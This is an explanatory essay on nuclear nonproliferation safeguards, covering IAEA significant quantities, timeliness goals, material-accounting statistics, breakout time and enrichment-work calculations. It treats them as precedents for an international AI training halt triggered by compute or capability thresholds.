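# Nuclear breakout time and enrichment thresholds as precedents for AI halts triggered by early signs

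## Why does nonproliferation act before a bomb exists?

Nuclear nonproliferation is the effort to keep nuclear weapons from spreading to states that do not have them. It rests on the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) and on inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Hardly any of the daily work involves weapons. Inspectors measure uranium, export officials vet shipments of equipment, and diplomats negotiate how far a country may process its fuel. They watch *precursors*, which are materials, facilities, inputs or abilities that come before the dangerous thing and are needed for it or point to it. Some people who worry about advanced artificial intelligence would like to use the same approach and halt the training of AI systems on early signs of danger. Whether they can depends a good deal on why the approach works for nuclear weapons, to the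 extent that it does.

### Fissile material and the two routes to it

A nuclear explosion is a chain reaction in which splitting atoms release neutrons that split more atoms. Fissile material is uranium or plutonium that can sustain such a reaction. The two isotopes that matter in practice are uranium-235 and plutonium-239. (Isotopes are atoms of the same element that differ only in their number of neutrons.) Neither occurs naturally in a form usable in a bomb, so a weapons programme has to make its material, buy it or steal it.

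The uranium route to a bomb requires enrichment, which raises the share of uranium-235. Natural uranium is only about 0.7% uranium-235, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics* (2009), and nearly all the rest is uranium-238. Enrichment is difficult and expensive because the two isotopes are chemically almost the same. A typical power reactor uses uranium enriched to 3.5 to 5%. Uranium at 20% or more counts as highly enriched, and weapons-grade usually means 90% or more, though any highly enriched uranium could be used in a weapon, given enough of it and enough skill.

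The plutonium route starts in a reactor, where neutrons turn some of the uranium into plutonium. A reprocessing plant then chemically separates the plutonium from the spent fuel. Separating two elements is easier than separating two isotopes of one element, but spent fuel is so radioactive that the work requires heavy shielding and remote handling.

Reactors make electricity, and enrichment plants make fuel for them. But the operator of a commercial enrichment plant could reconfigure it to make bomb material, and most of the difficulty discussed below comes from this overlap between civilian and military uses.

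In *Technologies Underlying Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1993), the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment judged that getting fissile material was the "greatest single obstacle" for most countries that wanted a bomb. It estimated that the cheapest open route to one bomb a year would cost about $200 million, and that a larger secret programme would cost 10 to 50 times as much, with no assurance of staying hidden. It also thought that outsiders had their best chance of detecting a weapons programme at this stage. There are fewer signs afterwards, because a state can field a workable weapon without testing it, and a very small number of finished bombs might escape notice.

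Some civilian chemical plants could switch to making nerve agents within weeks or months, and such plants are hundreds of times more numerous than nuclear ones, so the ability to make nerve agents is weak evidence that anyone intends to. By contrast, the Office of Technology Assessment argued that an uninspected nuclear plant in an NPT country would probably mean an illegal weapons programme.

Detection can fail even at the stage where it has the best chance of succeeding. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Western intelligence agencies missed one of Iraq's enrichment efforts entirely. Producing the material is also the slowest step only for a country that starts from ore. A country that has already done most of the enriching has nearly finished that step before others become alarmed about a bomb. Iran was in that position by 2022, when US officials estimated that it needed as little as a week to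 produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb and about a year for *weaponisation*, the work of turning that material into a usable weapon. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026) gives both estimates.

### What the treaty forbids and what it opens to inspection

The NPT recognises as nuclear-weapon states the five countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), the United Kingdom, France and China. Every other member joins as a non-nuclear-weapon state. Under Article II of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), these members promise not to "manufacture or otherwise acquire" a bomb or any other nuclear explosive, or to seek or accept help in making one.

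The prohibition in Article II of the Non-Proliferation Treaty is narrow. It does not limit enrichment, separated plutonium or the size of a stockpile. Article IV affirms an "inalienable right" to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes.

Article III fills part of the gap with inspection. Each non-nuclear-weapon state must accept *safeguards* on all nuclear material in its peaceful nuclear activities. Safeguards are the accounting, inspections and monitoring that the IAEA uses to check that this material stays in peaceful use. According to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*, 184 of the 188 states without nuclear weapons had a comprehensive safeguards agreement in force at the end of 2024. Of those, 137 had also accepted an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and wider access,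 including to undeclared sites.

If the negotiators had stopped at Article II, everything short of making a weapon would be lawful, and nobody would have a right to inspect it. A government could stockpile uranium enriched to 90%, call it fuel research, and leave the last steps for a small workshop. Proof of a breach would then arrive at about the same time as the bomb, and the states meant to enforce the rule would face a nuclear-armed offender. Article X makes the timing worse, because a member may leave the treaty on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests.

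According to the Department of Energy's *Introduction to International Safeguards*, the IAEA's board found North Korea in breach of its safeguards agreement in 1993, North Korea withdrew from the Nonproliferation Treaty in 2003, and it conducted its first nuclear test in 2006. Inspections gave other governments thirteen years of warning. They failed to use that time to prevent the test, but their failure is not a reason to want less warning.

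### Dangerous and safe activities in 1946

The reasoning is older than the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In November 1945 the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada called for enforceable safeguards on atomic energy. They also conceded that no safeguards could by themselves stop a nation bent on aggression. *The IAEA's Safeguards System as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's Verification Mechanism* (Carlson, Kuchinov and Shea, 2020) treats their declaration as the first international expression of the idea of safeguards.

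Two months later the US State Department asked five consultants, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, to work out what control would require. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, by Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946), is usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, after Dean Acheson, who chaired the supervising committee, and David Lilienthal, who chaired the consultants.

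The consultants began by looking for an inspection system that would make a ban on bombs work, and concluded unanimously that there wasn't one. Peaceful and military atomic development follow the same path most of the way, so an inspector would have to judge what the operator meant to do later. They cited an estimate that a single enrichment plant would need 300 inspectors, checking people as well as instruments, and they doubted that capable people would want such a dreary job. They also pointed out that inspectors could not search intelligently for a factory whose operating principle they had never heard of. A force that did only police work would fall behind the science and stop recognising new dangers.

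So Barnard and colleagues proposed that an international authority, instead of national governments, own the uranium mines and run the plants that make fissile material. If only the authority may mine uranium, any other mine is a "red light" the day it opens. Inspectors only have to prove that the mine exists, without waiting to see where the ore goes. The proposal was meant to give other nations unambiguous danger signals early enough to act on them.

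The scheme depended on the physics of uranium, which they wrote was the only material that could start the production of fissile material on a significant scale. Thorium could help, but only once uranium was available. Control would have been much harder if atomic energy could have been obtained from common materials such as clay or iron.

The consultants needed a line between dangerous and safe activities to decide what the authority should own. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* counts an activity as dangerous if, as it stands or after subtle alterations, it provides a way to get raw material, produce fissile material of suitable quality and quantity, or turn that material into a weapon. Uranium mining therefore counted as dangerous, although a mine is many steps away from a bomb. So did enrichment, reactors that make plutonium, the plants that extract it, and research on atomic explosives.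 Small research reactors and radioactive tracers for medicine and science were safe. Power reactors were a marginal case. The consultants would allow them under light supervision if they ran on "denatured" fuel, meaning uranium or plutonium spoiled for explosive use, because diverting the fuel from one such reactor into a few weapons might take two or three years.

The Acheson-Lilienthal Report predicted that the line between safe and dangerous materials would move. It has moved for plutonium, and denatured plutonium no longer looks safe. The Union of Concerned Scientists now holds that every isotopic mix of plutonium needs rigorous safeguards, since states with advanced weapons skills could make weapons even from the kind that ordinary power reactors produce.

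A version of the plan went to the United Nations, where the Soviet Union vetoed it. Carlson and colleagues recount how safeguards developed through trade instead. Exporting countries required their customers to promise peaceful use, some sent their own inspectors, and the IAEA gradually took over this work after its founding in 1957. The NPT then left enrichment and reprocessing in national hands under international inspection, nearly the arrangement that the 1946 consultants had called hopeless. It has gone better than they feared. President Kennedy worried in 1963 that there might be 15 to 20 nuclear powers by 1975, but fewer than ten countries have nuclear weapons today, though it is hard to know how much of this is due to inspectors.

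### The export trigger list

Article III, paragraph 2, of the NPT also bars members from supplying nuclear material, or equipment "especially designed or prepared" for making it, to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless safeguards apply. The treaty does not define that equipment, so fifteen supplier states met in Vienna between 1971 and 1974, under the Swiss professor Claude Zangger, to settle what the phrase covered.

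By 1972 the Zangger Committee's members had agreed on two memoranda, one for materials and one for equipment, which the IAEA circulated in September 1974. The committee's *History* explains the nickname "trigger list": exporting a listed item "triggers" IAEA safeguards. This is also a trigger in the sense that matters for AI, a condition agreed in advance that calls for a stated response when it is met. The response here is mild, because the sale still goes ahead, subject to inspection. The memoranda are not legally binding by themselves, and members put them into effect through their own export laws. The committee has had to clarify the equipment list eight times as technology changed.

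In May 1974, before the list was public, India exploded a nuclear device. Canada had sold India the reactor that helped produce the plutonium, and the United States had supplied heavy water. In the National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative*, Kissinger, then US secretary of state, tells Canada's foreign minister that American safeguards were "lousy" too. In response to the test, the suppliers formed a second club, the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Its 1977 guidelines, which the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Nuclear Suppliers Group* summarises, call for restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing technology at all, because the suppliers had concluded that some precursors were too close to a bomb to sell on the condition of inspection alone.

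### Four uses of the same precursor

People can use a precursor to plan inspections, cap an activity, raise an alarm or justify a response. They easily confuse these uses because the same kilograms of uranium may be relevant to all four, as with Iran's stockpile.

For planning, the IAEA sorts nuclear material by how directly it could be used in a bomb. According to the Department of Energy, IAEA inspectors aim to detect the loss of a significant quantity (roughly, enough to make a bomb possible) within a month for fresh highly enriched uranium and within a year for low-enriched uranium. Japan's uranium goes through the same accounting as Iran's, so the checks don't imply suspicion of any country.

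Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran was to hold no more than 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that enrichment plants process, at 3.67% uranium-235. That limit and others kept Iran at least a year away from having enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, an interval that analysts call breakout time. A former White House official cited by the Congressional Research Service described the year as time to organise an international response. A country that exceeds such a cap violates its commitment even if it is not building a bomb.

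An alarm means that something needs explaining. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes a plant at Isfahan that Iran declared on 12 June 2025. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but Israel began its bombing campaign, which the United States later joined, that morning. In November 2026 the IAEA still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reports that four Western governments complained that the agency had lost *continuity of knowledge*, its unbroken record of where the highly enriched uranium was, for a year and a half.

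Justifying a response requires the strongest evidence. Formally, the IAEA's board refers a case to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions or authorise force. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants in June 2025 without waiting for the Council, and nuclear sites came under attack again in the war that began on 28 February 2026, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). Yet a public US intelligence assessment from 2025 had stated that "Iran is not building a nuclear weapon". Whether or not the strikes were right, a figure used to decide how often inspectors visit does not show what a government intends, and anyone who uses it as evidence of intent needs a further argument.

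### What a halt in AI training would mean

A *frontier model* is an AI model at least as capable as the best existing ones. Developers train it by running a large network of adjustable numbers over enormous amounts of text, images and practice tasks, and repeatedly correcting the numbers until the model performs well. *Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) this takes, which exceeds 10^25 for leading models. Developers can estimate it before training from the number of chips, their speed and the length of the run. This makes compute useful as a precursor, though it gives only a rough idea of what the model will be able to do.

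Capability tests measure more directly what a model can do. Evaluators give the model tasks, such as breaking into a practice computer network or doing AI research unaided, and score the results. But developers must at least partly train a model before anyone can test it, so a test may find a dangerous ability only after the model has it.

An international AI halt triggered by an early sign would combine such a measurement with a commitment to act on it. Governments would agree in advance on a trigger, perhaps a total of training compute or a score on a test (proposals differ). Each participating country would promise to stop frontier training when anyone reached the trigger, and to let the others check that it had stopped. No such agreement is in force. Its drafters would have to settle who takes the measurement, who declares that the trigger has been met, and under what conditions training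 could resume.

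## How much missing material matters, and how soon must inspectors notice?

Anyone who sets a trigger has to choose a number, as the IAEA did for nuclear material in the 1970s. Its model safeguards agreement for NPT members set the objective as "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material", along with deterring diversion through the risk of early detection. (Diversion means taking material out of peaceful use.) The agreement left "timely" and "significant" undefined. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran, 2005) reports that a panel of safeguards experts sent the agency figures for both terms in 1977. The panel offered them as provisional guidelines for planning and evaluating inspections, not as requirements, and inspectors still use them for planning.

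### The significant quantity

The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) defines a significant quantity (SQ) as the approximate amount of nuclear material at which the possibility of making a bomb cannot be ruled out. An SQ allows for unavoidable losses during manufacturing. It is not the same as a critical mass, which is the amount needed to sustain a chain reaction.

| Material | One significant quantity |
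|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg |
| Uranium-233 (a fissile isotope that reactors make from thorium) | 8 kg |
| Highly enriched uranium (20% uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 |
| Uranium below 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235, or 10 tonnes of natural uranium, or 20 tonnes of depleted uranium |
| Thorium | 20 tonnes |

The first three materials are "direct-use", meaning they could go into a bomb without further enrichment or time in a reactor. The other two are "indirect-use" and need more processing first, so the IAEA tolerates larger amounts before it considers a bomb possible.

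### Conversion times and timeliness goals

To decide how quickly inspectors must notice a loss, the IAEA estimates a *conversion time* for each form of material, which is how long a state would need to turn the diverted material into the finished metal components of a bomb. The estimate excludes transport beforehand and assembly afterwards. The timeliness goals beside the estimates come from the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2001).

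| Starting material | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium, highly enriched uranium or uranium-233 as metal | 7–10 days | One month |
| The same materials as fresh compounds, mixtures or scrap | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| The same materials inside irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Uranium below 20%, or thorium | 3–12 months | One year |

Inspectors have to check material more often if it could be made into a bomb more quickly. They need to check separated plutonium in a store about once a month. They can check plutonium in spent fuel less often, because a thief would first have to extract it from the dangerously radioactive fuel, and they can check natural uranium once a year. The IAEA may relax these timing goals for a state if it has concluded that the state has no undeclared nuclear material or activities.

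Conversion times are calculated as if the state had already finished everything else. It has built the conversion and manufacturing plants it needs, tested the processes with harmless substitute materials, and made and tested all the non-nuclear parts. This assumption is very pessimistic, because hardly any real programme has done all this when material goes missing. The conversion times leave out, for example, the year of weaponisation that US officials thought Iran still needed in 2022.

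The IAEA chose the assumption because an inspector in a fuel plant can count fuel but can't see into a workshop that might exist elsewhere in the country. The agency's inspection criteria therefore assume that nobody can rule out such a workshop, whatever else they know about the state. A careful planner would also leave the theft until last, because taking material that inspectors monitor is risky to do early. The 2001 glossary describes a diverter who arranges the steps to keep the risk of discovery low until at least one bomb exists. If the assumption is too pessimistic, the IAEA makes some unnecessary visits, but inspectors relying on one that was too optimistic could reach the plant after the bomb was built.

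Even so, Cochran finds the goals hard to defend. Cochran checked the estimate of 7 to 10 days for metal against how fast Los Alamos worked in 1945 and thinks it is reasonable. If so, a one-month goal is longer than the process it is supposed to interrupt. A month is also too short for diplomacy, because there would hardly be time for the IAEA's staff to write their report, let alone for the agency's board to take the matter to the Security Council. Cochran adds that inspections are less frequent than the goals call for, because resources are tight and member countries resist them.

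This criticism seems right for a state that had everything ready, and the goals would give little or no useful warning in that case. Most states would not have everything ready, and for them a month may be enough. Inspections are also partly meant to deter, and deterrence depends on what a government fears will happen, so it doesn't require inspectors to detect every diversion in time.

The requirements also change abruptly between categories. A stock of 375 kg of uranium enriched to just under 20% contains about 75 kg of uranium-235, so it counts as one SQ and inspectors have a year to notice its loss. At 20%, nearly the same uranium counts as three SQs, and they have a month. Cochran points out that further enrichment could turn the one SQ into about three SQs of weapons-grade material. Some jump of this kind is hard to avoid when a rule divides a continuous quantity into categories, and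 a state that wants the looser rules knows to stop enriching just below 20%.

### Checking things that can be counted

The inspection goal at a plant has two components, quantity and timeliness. For quantity, inspectors try to establish that nobody removed an SQ or more over the accounting period, usually a year, whether all at once or a little at a time. For timeliness, they check periodically for an abrupt loss of the same size. Heinonen (2017), a former head of safeguards at the IAEA, notes that in practice the agency gives more weight to quantity than to timeliness when it evaluates its own work.

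When material comes in items such as fuel assemblies or sealed cans, inspectors count the items and measure a random sample. *Detection probability* is the chance that they find a diversion if one has happened. The IAEA commonly plans its samples for a detection probability of 90%, 50% or 20%, depending on how much assurance it wants.

Suppose a store holds 100 cans with 2 kg of plutonium in each. Somebody who wants 8 kg has to empty at least four of them. The IAEA's approximate formula for the number of cans to check is

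n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

where N is the number of cans, D is the number the thief must empty, and β is the chance of missing all of them that the inspectors will accept. For a 90% chance of finding an empty can, they have to check 44. For 50% they check 16, and for 20% only 6. The formula assumes that a check always recognises an empty can. A cleverer thief would shave 80 g from every can instead, so inspectors measure some of the sample much more precisely to catch small shortfalls.

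### Material unaccounted for

Nuclear material is harder to account for in plants that handle it in bulk, as powder, liquid or gas. Their operators periodically take the opening inventory, add what came in, subtract what went out, and compare the result with what they can physically measure. The IAEA calls the difference *material unaccounted for* (MUF). Where everything comes in countable items, MUF should be zero, and any other figure needs investigating. In a bulk plant, MUF is almost never zero, even if everyone is honest.

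Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman (2014), in *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?*, list the usual reasons that material appears to be missing: powder that sticks to equipment and collects in cracks, scrap and waste that are hard to measure, operator mistakes, theft, and diversion. The missing amount alone doesn't show which cause is responsible. The IAEA expects a measurement error of about 0.2% when an enrichment plant closes its material balance, 1% for a plutonium reprocessing plant, and 25% for a separate waste store. It set these values in the 1970s.

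According to the International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM), Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant should separate about 8,000 kg of plutonium a year at full capacity. At a plant that size, a 1% error gives the annual MUF a standard deviation (a measure of how widely the results scatter) of 80 kg, or ten SQs. Even if nobody had diverted any plutonium, the plant would show a gain or loss of more than 80 kg in roughly one year out of three.

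If inspectors accept a false alarm in 5% of years when nothing is missing, they should set the alarm threshold 1.645 standard deviations above zero, at about 132 kg. A real loss of 132 kg would then set off the alarm only half the time, since measurement error is as likely to hide part of a loss as to exaggerate it. For a 95% chance of an alarm, the real loss has to be another 1.645 standard deviations larger, or 3.29 in all. This is the multiplier in the formula that Lyman (2005) cites from earlier IAEA practice in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* Rounding it to 3.3 and multiplying by the standard deviation of 80 kg gives 264 kg, or 33 significant quantities.

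So accounting alone can reliably detect only losses of at least 33 times the amount that the IAEA set out to detect. Smaller losses can still trip the alarm, but are less likely to. With the same threshold, a plant that lost one SQ would set off the alarm about 6% of the time, compared with 5% for a plant that lost nothing. Lyman recounts that Marvin Miller of MIT made this argument in 1990 and estimated that the smallest reliably detectable loss at Rokkasho would be 246 kg.

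Missing material is harder to detect at larger plants, because the measurement error is a percentage and the SQ is a fixed weight. A small German plant at Karlsruhe produced around 300 kg of plutonium a year. With the same 1% error, inspectors there would reliably detect losses starting at about 10 kg, not far above one SQ. Kuperman and colleagues counted only five commercial reprocessing plants in operation in 2012, so the problem is worst at a few sites that handle a lot of plutonium.

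The IAEA once had an official but relaxed standard, the "accountancy verification goal," based on what the instruments of the day could detect. The agency's 1991 criteria dropped the term. Some people saw this as a tightening of standards, but Lyman suspects it also helped to hide "embarrassingly poor" capabilities. According to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (2017), a Washington think tank, the IAEA stopped publishing its performance in verifying direct-use material in 2010, and its reports no longer separate the quantity goal from the timeliness goal. This makes it harder for outsiders to judge how often the agency meets its own targets.

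### False alarms

Inspectors could catch smaller losses by lowering the alarm threshold, but they would also falsely accuse honest plants more often. The 2022 glossary gives 1% as an example of a false-alarm rate. If inspectors limited false alarms to 1% at the 8,000 kg plant and accepted a 90% chance of detection, the smallest loss they could reliably find would rise to about 290 kg.

Lyman argued in 2005 that the balance between false alarms and missed detections was wrong. He reasoned that people had put up with many false alarms at airports after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and that plutonium surely deserved as much caution. His later paper with Kuperman and Sokolow gives more space to the harm false alarms do. They interrupt production, and operators who hear too many may start to ignore the system or even switch it off, so that real losses go unnoticed. Any trigger that depends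 on a measurement has a rate of false alarms and a rate of missed detections, even if its designers don't state them.

### Cameras, samples and round-the-clock inspectors

One remedy is to take inventory more often. In a single week the example plant would handle about 154 kg. One per cent of that is 1.5 kg, so reliable detection would begin near 5 kg, which is below one SQ. (This ignores the error in measuring what is still inside the pipes.) Miller showed that weekly inventories could catch an abrupt loss of one SQ. But emptying, cleaning and measuring a large plant takes about a week, so a plant inventoried weekly would have no time to operate. Plants can instead use *near-real-time accountancy*, in which the operator keeps detailed running records and estimates the material in process without stopping the plant. How well this works depends on the accuracy of those estimates.

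Slow theft is also hard to detect. Someone who steals 8 kg over a year needs to take only about 150 g a week, which is too small to distinguish from the weekly measurement error. Adding up the weekly results helps with random errors, because they tend to cancel out, but not with an instrument that always reads slightly high.

Inspectors therefore also watch what people do with the material. *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards* (Ehinger and Johnson, 2009) describes this practice at Karlsruhe, where inspectors were on duty or on call at all hours. They copied readings from the paper charts of 25 tanks and used them to settle discrepancies, since it would have been very hard for an operator to fake so many charts consistently. They could also tell at a glance from the charts what the plant was doing, which became harder when later plants replaced the charts with databases. Inspectors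 helped analyze samples at a nearby laboratory, and the IAEA eventually adopted laboratories at the plants.

Seals on tanks and cameras over spent-fuel pools fill some of the remaining gaps, although a reprocessing plant has too many pipes, valves and pumps for cameras to cover them all. At enrichment plants, inspectors sample tiny particles that settle on surfaces, which can show enrichment beyond the declared level. Miller, whom Cochran quotes, wrote that confidence in the IAEA's ability to detect such enrichment had improved dramatically since the agency introduced the technique in 1995.

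These measures make diversion riskier and may well deter it, but their contribution is hard to express as a probability, and they can't show what happened once a large MUF has appeared. At a plutonium fuel factory in Tokaimura, Japan, the MUF had reached about 69 kg by 1994. The operator believed that powder was stuck in its gloveboxes, the sealed cabinets where workers handle plutonium. The instrument for measuring this powder was off by about 15%, so the IAEA couldn't rule out the loss of an SQ. It wanted the operator to cut the gloveboxes open, but the operator refused until a campaign group made the dispute public. Lyman reports that the clean-out cost $100 million and that the MUF was below 10 kg by November 1996, which may still have been more than one SQ.

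A pipe at Britain's Thorp reprocessing plant leaked for about eight months before anyone noticed, even though nobody was trying to hide the loss, as a thief would. The spilled liquid contained some 190 kg of plutonium, nearly 24 SQs. European inspectors were responsible for safeguards at the plant under the same one-month goal. To the accounting system's credit, the plant's safeguards department was the first to notice a problem, in March 2005, while several safety indicators were malfunctioning. Confirming the leak took another month.

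At Tokaimura the alarm came early enough, but it took years to explain the missing material. A timeliness goal covers only the time until inspectors notice a loss, and other governments can't do much until someone has also established what the loss means.

### The dispute over eight kilograms

Cochran's organisation, the Natural Resources Defense Council, argued that the significant quantities for plutonium and highly enriched uranium were technically indefensible and should be cut to about an eighth of their current values. The US Department of Energy uses a figure of 4 kg for plutonium, half the IAEA's 8 kg.

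Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, replies that the SQ is a number for planning inspections, and that people misread it as the approximate amount in one bomb or the minimum needed to make one. The Department of Energy gets a different number because it makes different assumptions about the adversary. Changing the SQ would also be expensive. Halving the plutonium figure would mean inspecting about twice as often, and the agency is chronically short of money, so every proposal to change it becomes a political fight among the members. Moore still concedes that if someone could divert enough material for a bomb while staying below the SQ, the system arguably has a gap.

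The critics have the stronger argument about the definition. The IAEA's own wording ties the figure to the physical possibility of making a bomb, not just to what planners find useful. If a competent state could make one with less than 8 kg, that possibility begins below 8 kg.

The practical benefit of a lower SQ is less clear, because it would mostly tighten safeguards where they already work. In the store with 100 cans, an SQ of 4 kg would raise the sample needed for a 90% chance of detection from 44 cans to 69, and an SQ of 1 kg would raise it to 90. Inspectors would have more work, but they could detect smaller losses. At the 8,000 kg plant, reliable detection by accounting would still begin at 264 kg, so the IAEA would miss its target by a wider margin.

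### Diversion below one significant quantity

The SQ only determines how thoroughly inspectors look for missing material; it doesn't permit a state to divert smaller amounts. Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, diversion means removing nuclear material from peaceful activities for a nuclear explosive or "for purposes unknown", and the definition has no minimum amount. A government that secretly takes 1 kg of plutonium has broken its agreement, and the IAEA doesn't have to prove that it wanted a bomb.

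Inspectors can have grounds for concern even when no material is missing. The 2001 glossary's examples of possible anomalies include refusing an inspector access, tampering with IAEA equipment and significantly changing a plant without reporting it. The agency's board decides whether an anomaly becomes a formal finding of a breach.

### Iraq and the state as a whole

All this accounting covers only material that a state has declared. Iraq had a comprehensive safeguards agreement, and the IAEA was checking the material it had declared. After the Gulf War in 1991, inspectors discovered a secret nuclear programme with undeclared material and sites, which better scales and larger samples would not have found. The IAEA had been checking that declarations were correct, and now it also had to check that they were complete. An IAEA brochure on the reforms describes the new aim as credible assurance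 about the absence of undeclared material and activities, as well as about declared material.

In 1993 the agency began a programme to strengthen safeguards that led to the Additional Protocol of 1997, which gave inspectors wider access. In 1999 it was able to conclude for the first time that *all* nuclear material in a particular country was in peaceful use. From the early 2000s it wrote a separate inspection plan for one state after another, an approach it calls the *state-level concept*.

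To write such a plan, analysts map every technically plausible path by which the country could acquire one SQ in a form usable for a bomb. For example, it might take spent fuel from a declared store, secretly reprocess it at a declared plant, and turn the plutonium into metal at a hidden site. Inspectors then concentrate on the steps where detection matters most. The analysts also consider what nuclear industry the country has and how well the country cooperates, but the path analysis involves no judgement about whether its government wants a bomb. The IAEA (2014) assured its members that the approach gave neither side new rights or obligations, and that accounting for nuclear material would remain central.

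Critics doubt that inspections of declared plants are as strong as they were. Where the IAEA concludes that a state has nothing hidden, it may inspect that state's declared plants less intensively, and by 2010 it was doing so in 47 states. Kuperman and colleagues approve of looking for secret plants and of less predictable inspections, but they point out that reducing inspections makes sense only if the IAEA can find every secret plant in the country and nobody can ship diverted material to a second country for processing. According to Lyman, even the agency's head of safeguards had conceded that the Additional Protocol was not enough to guarantee the discovery of all undeclared activities. If such a state does have a hidden plant, the IAEA will have relaxed the checks that might have detected material being diverted to it.

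## How are enrichment levels turned into a breakout time?

The IAEA's conversion times are the same for every country, regardless of its equipment. Governments negotiating with Iran needed an estimate based on that country's known uranium stock and centrifuges, so they used *breakout time*, the time a country would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. To calculate it, analysts have to convert enrichment percentages into enrichment work, because the percentages alone are a poor guide to how much work is left.

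### Most of the work comes early

Enriching uranium to 20% takes about nine-tenths of the effort needed to reach 90%, because enrichment removes uranium-238 and most of it is removed early. Of 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about 7 are uranium-235. If a plant keeps all seven (real plants lose some), about 190 atoms remain at 3.67%, so the plant has already removed some 810. At 20% there are 35 atoms left, at 60% about 12, and at 90% about 8. Going from 20% to 90% means removing only 27 more.

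Effort isn't exactly proportional to the atoms removed, so engineers measure it in *separative work units* (SWU). An enrichment plant takes in feed and puts out two streams: a product richer in uranium-235, and a waste stream called tails that is poorer in it. MIT's *Additional Note on Uranium Enrichment and Separative Work* (2001) links the streams with two balance equations, one for all the uranium and one for the uranium-235:

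F = P + T

F × x_F = P × x_P + T × x_T

F, P and T are the masses of feed, product and tails, and each x is the fraction of uranium-235 in that stream. The work also depends on a *value function*, which Energy Education's *Separative work unit* gives as

V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x))

V is zero for an even mixture of the two isotopes and rises as the material gets purer in either direction. The separative work is the value of what comes out minus the value of what went in:

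SWU = P × V(x_P) + T × V(x_T) − F × V(x_F)

To make 1 kg of 90% uranium from natural uranium, with tails at 0.3%, a plant needs 218 kg of feed. The formula gives 1.8 + 1,253.8 − 1,062.6, or 193 SWU. One significant quantity (25 kg of uranium-235) is about 27.8 kg of 90% uranium and takes about 5,400 SWU. Starting from richer feed leaves much less to do:

| Starting material | SWU still needed per kg of 90% uranium | Share of the work already done |
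|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium (0.711%) | 193 | 0% |
| 3.67% | 69 | 64% |
| 20% | 18 | 90% |
| 60% | 4.5 | 98% |

Analysts sometimes instead compare the work that has gone into each kilogram of uranium-235. That gives slightly lower shares of 59%, 89% and 97.5%, because it ignores the uranium-235 that later enrichment will lose to the tails. Published rules of thumb roughly agree with both sets of figures. Wisconsin Project's *Iran's Nuclear Timetable* puts reactor-grade uranium at "about two-thirds" of the way, and Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020) puts 20% uranium at about 90%.

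Breakout time depends partly on how much uranium-235 the operator leaves in the tails. *Iran's Stockpile of Highly Enriched Uranium* (Goldston, 2026) calculates that Iran had put about 55,330 SWU into its 440.9 kg of 60% uranium, 99% of the work needed to reach 90%, and had only 564 SWU left to do. The paper's estimate that this stock would yield material for nine bombs implies tails still enriched to about 20%. With tails at 0.3%, the stock would yield material for ten bombs, but the remaining work would more than double. A government in a hurry, with plenty of feed, would accept less material in order to finish sooner.

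### Where the 20% line comes from

Nothing in the formula changes abruptly at 20%, the line between low-enriched and highly enriched uranium. *On the Origins and Significance of the Limit Demarcating Low-Enriched Uranium* (Brown and Glaser, 2016) traces the 20% line to a 1954 memorandum by Lawrence Hafstad, who ran reactor development at the US Atomic Energy Commission. President Eisenhower had just offered other countries help with peaceful nuclear technology. A policy directive required that the fuel for exported research reactors be "of less than weapons grade", but nobody had officially defined that phrase.

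Hafstad proposed treating uranium enriched up to 10% as safe in any amount. Uranium enriched to between 10% and 20% would be acceptable only if a country's total holding stayed below a set mass. Hafstad thought that making a bomb from the permitted amount would take "the utmost ingenuity", but didn't rule it out. The proposal went as high as 20% because of reactor performance. Fuel at that level needed only 20 to 25% more uranium-235 than the weapons-grade fuel in American research reactors, so customers would lose little by using it.

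The mass limit soon failed, because customers bought larger reactors than Hafstad had expected, and a single one could use up most of a country's allowance. In 1958 the United States dropped the 20% ceiling as well and began exporting weapons-grade fuel. By 1978 it had shipped almost 18 tonnes of highly enriched uranium. It then started converting research reactors back to fuel below 20%, but did not restore the mass limit. In 1980 the IAEA's first safeguards glossary, which Moore cites, defined uranium at 20% or more as direct-use material.

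The missing condition matters again now that designers of small power reactors want fuel enriched to between 10% and 20%, known as high-assay low-enriched uranium. Five scientists, including the weapons physicist Richard Garwin, argued in *Science* in June 2024 that such fuel could be used directly in a bomb. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2024), which employs one of the five, summarised their worry that other countries could legally make and process weapons-usable material, and that there would no longer be a sharp distinction between peaceful and military programmes.

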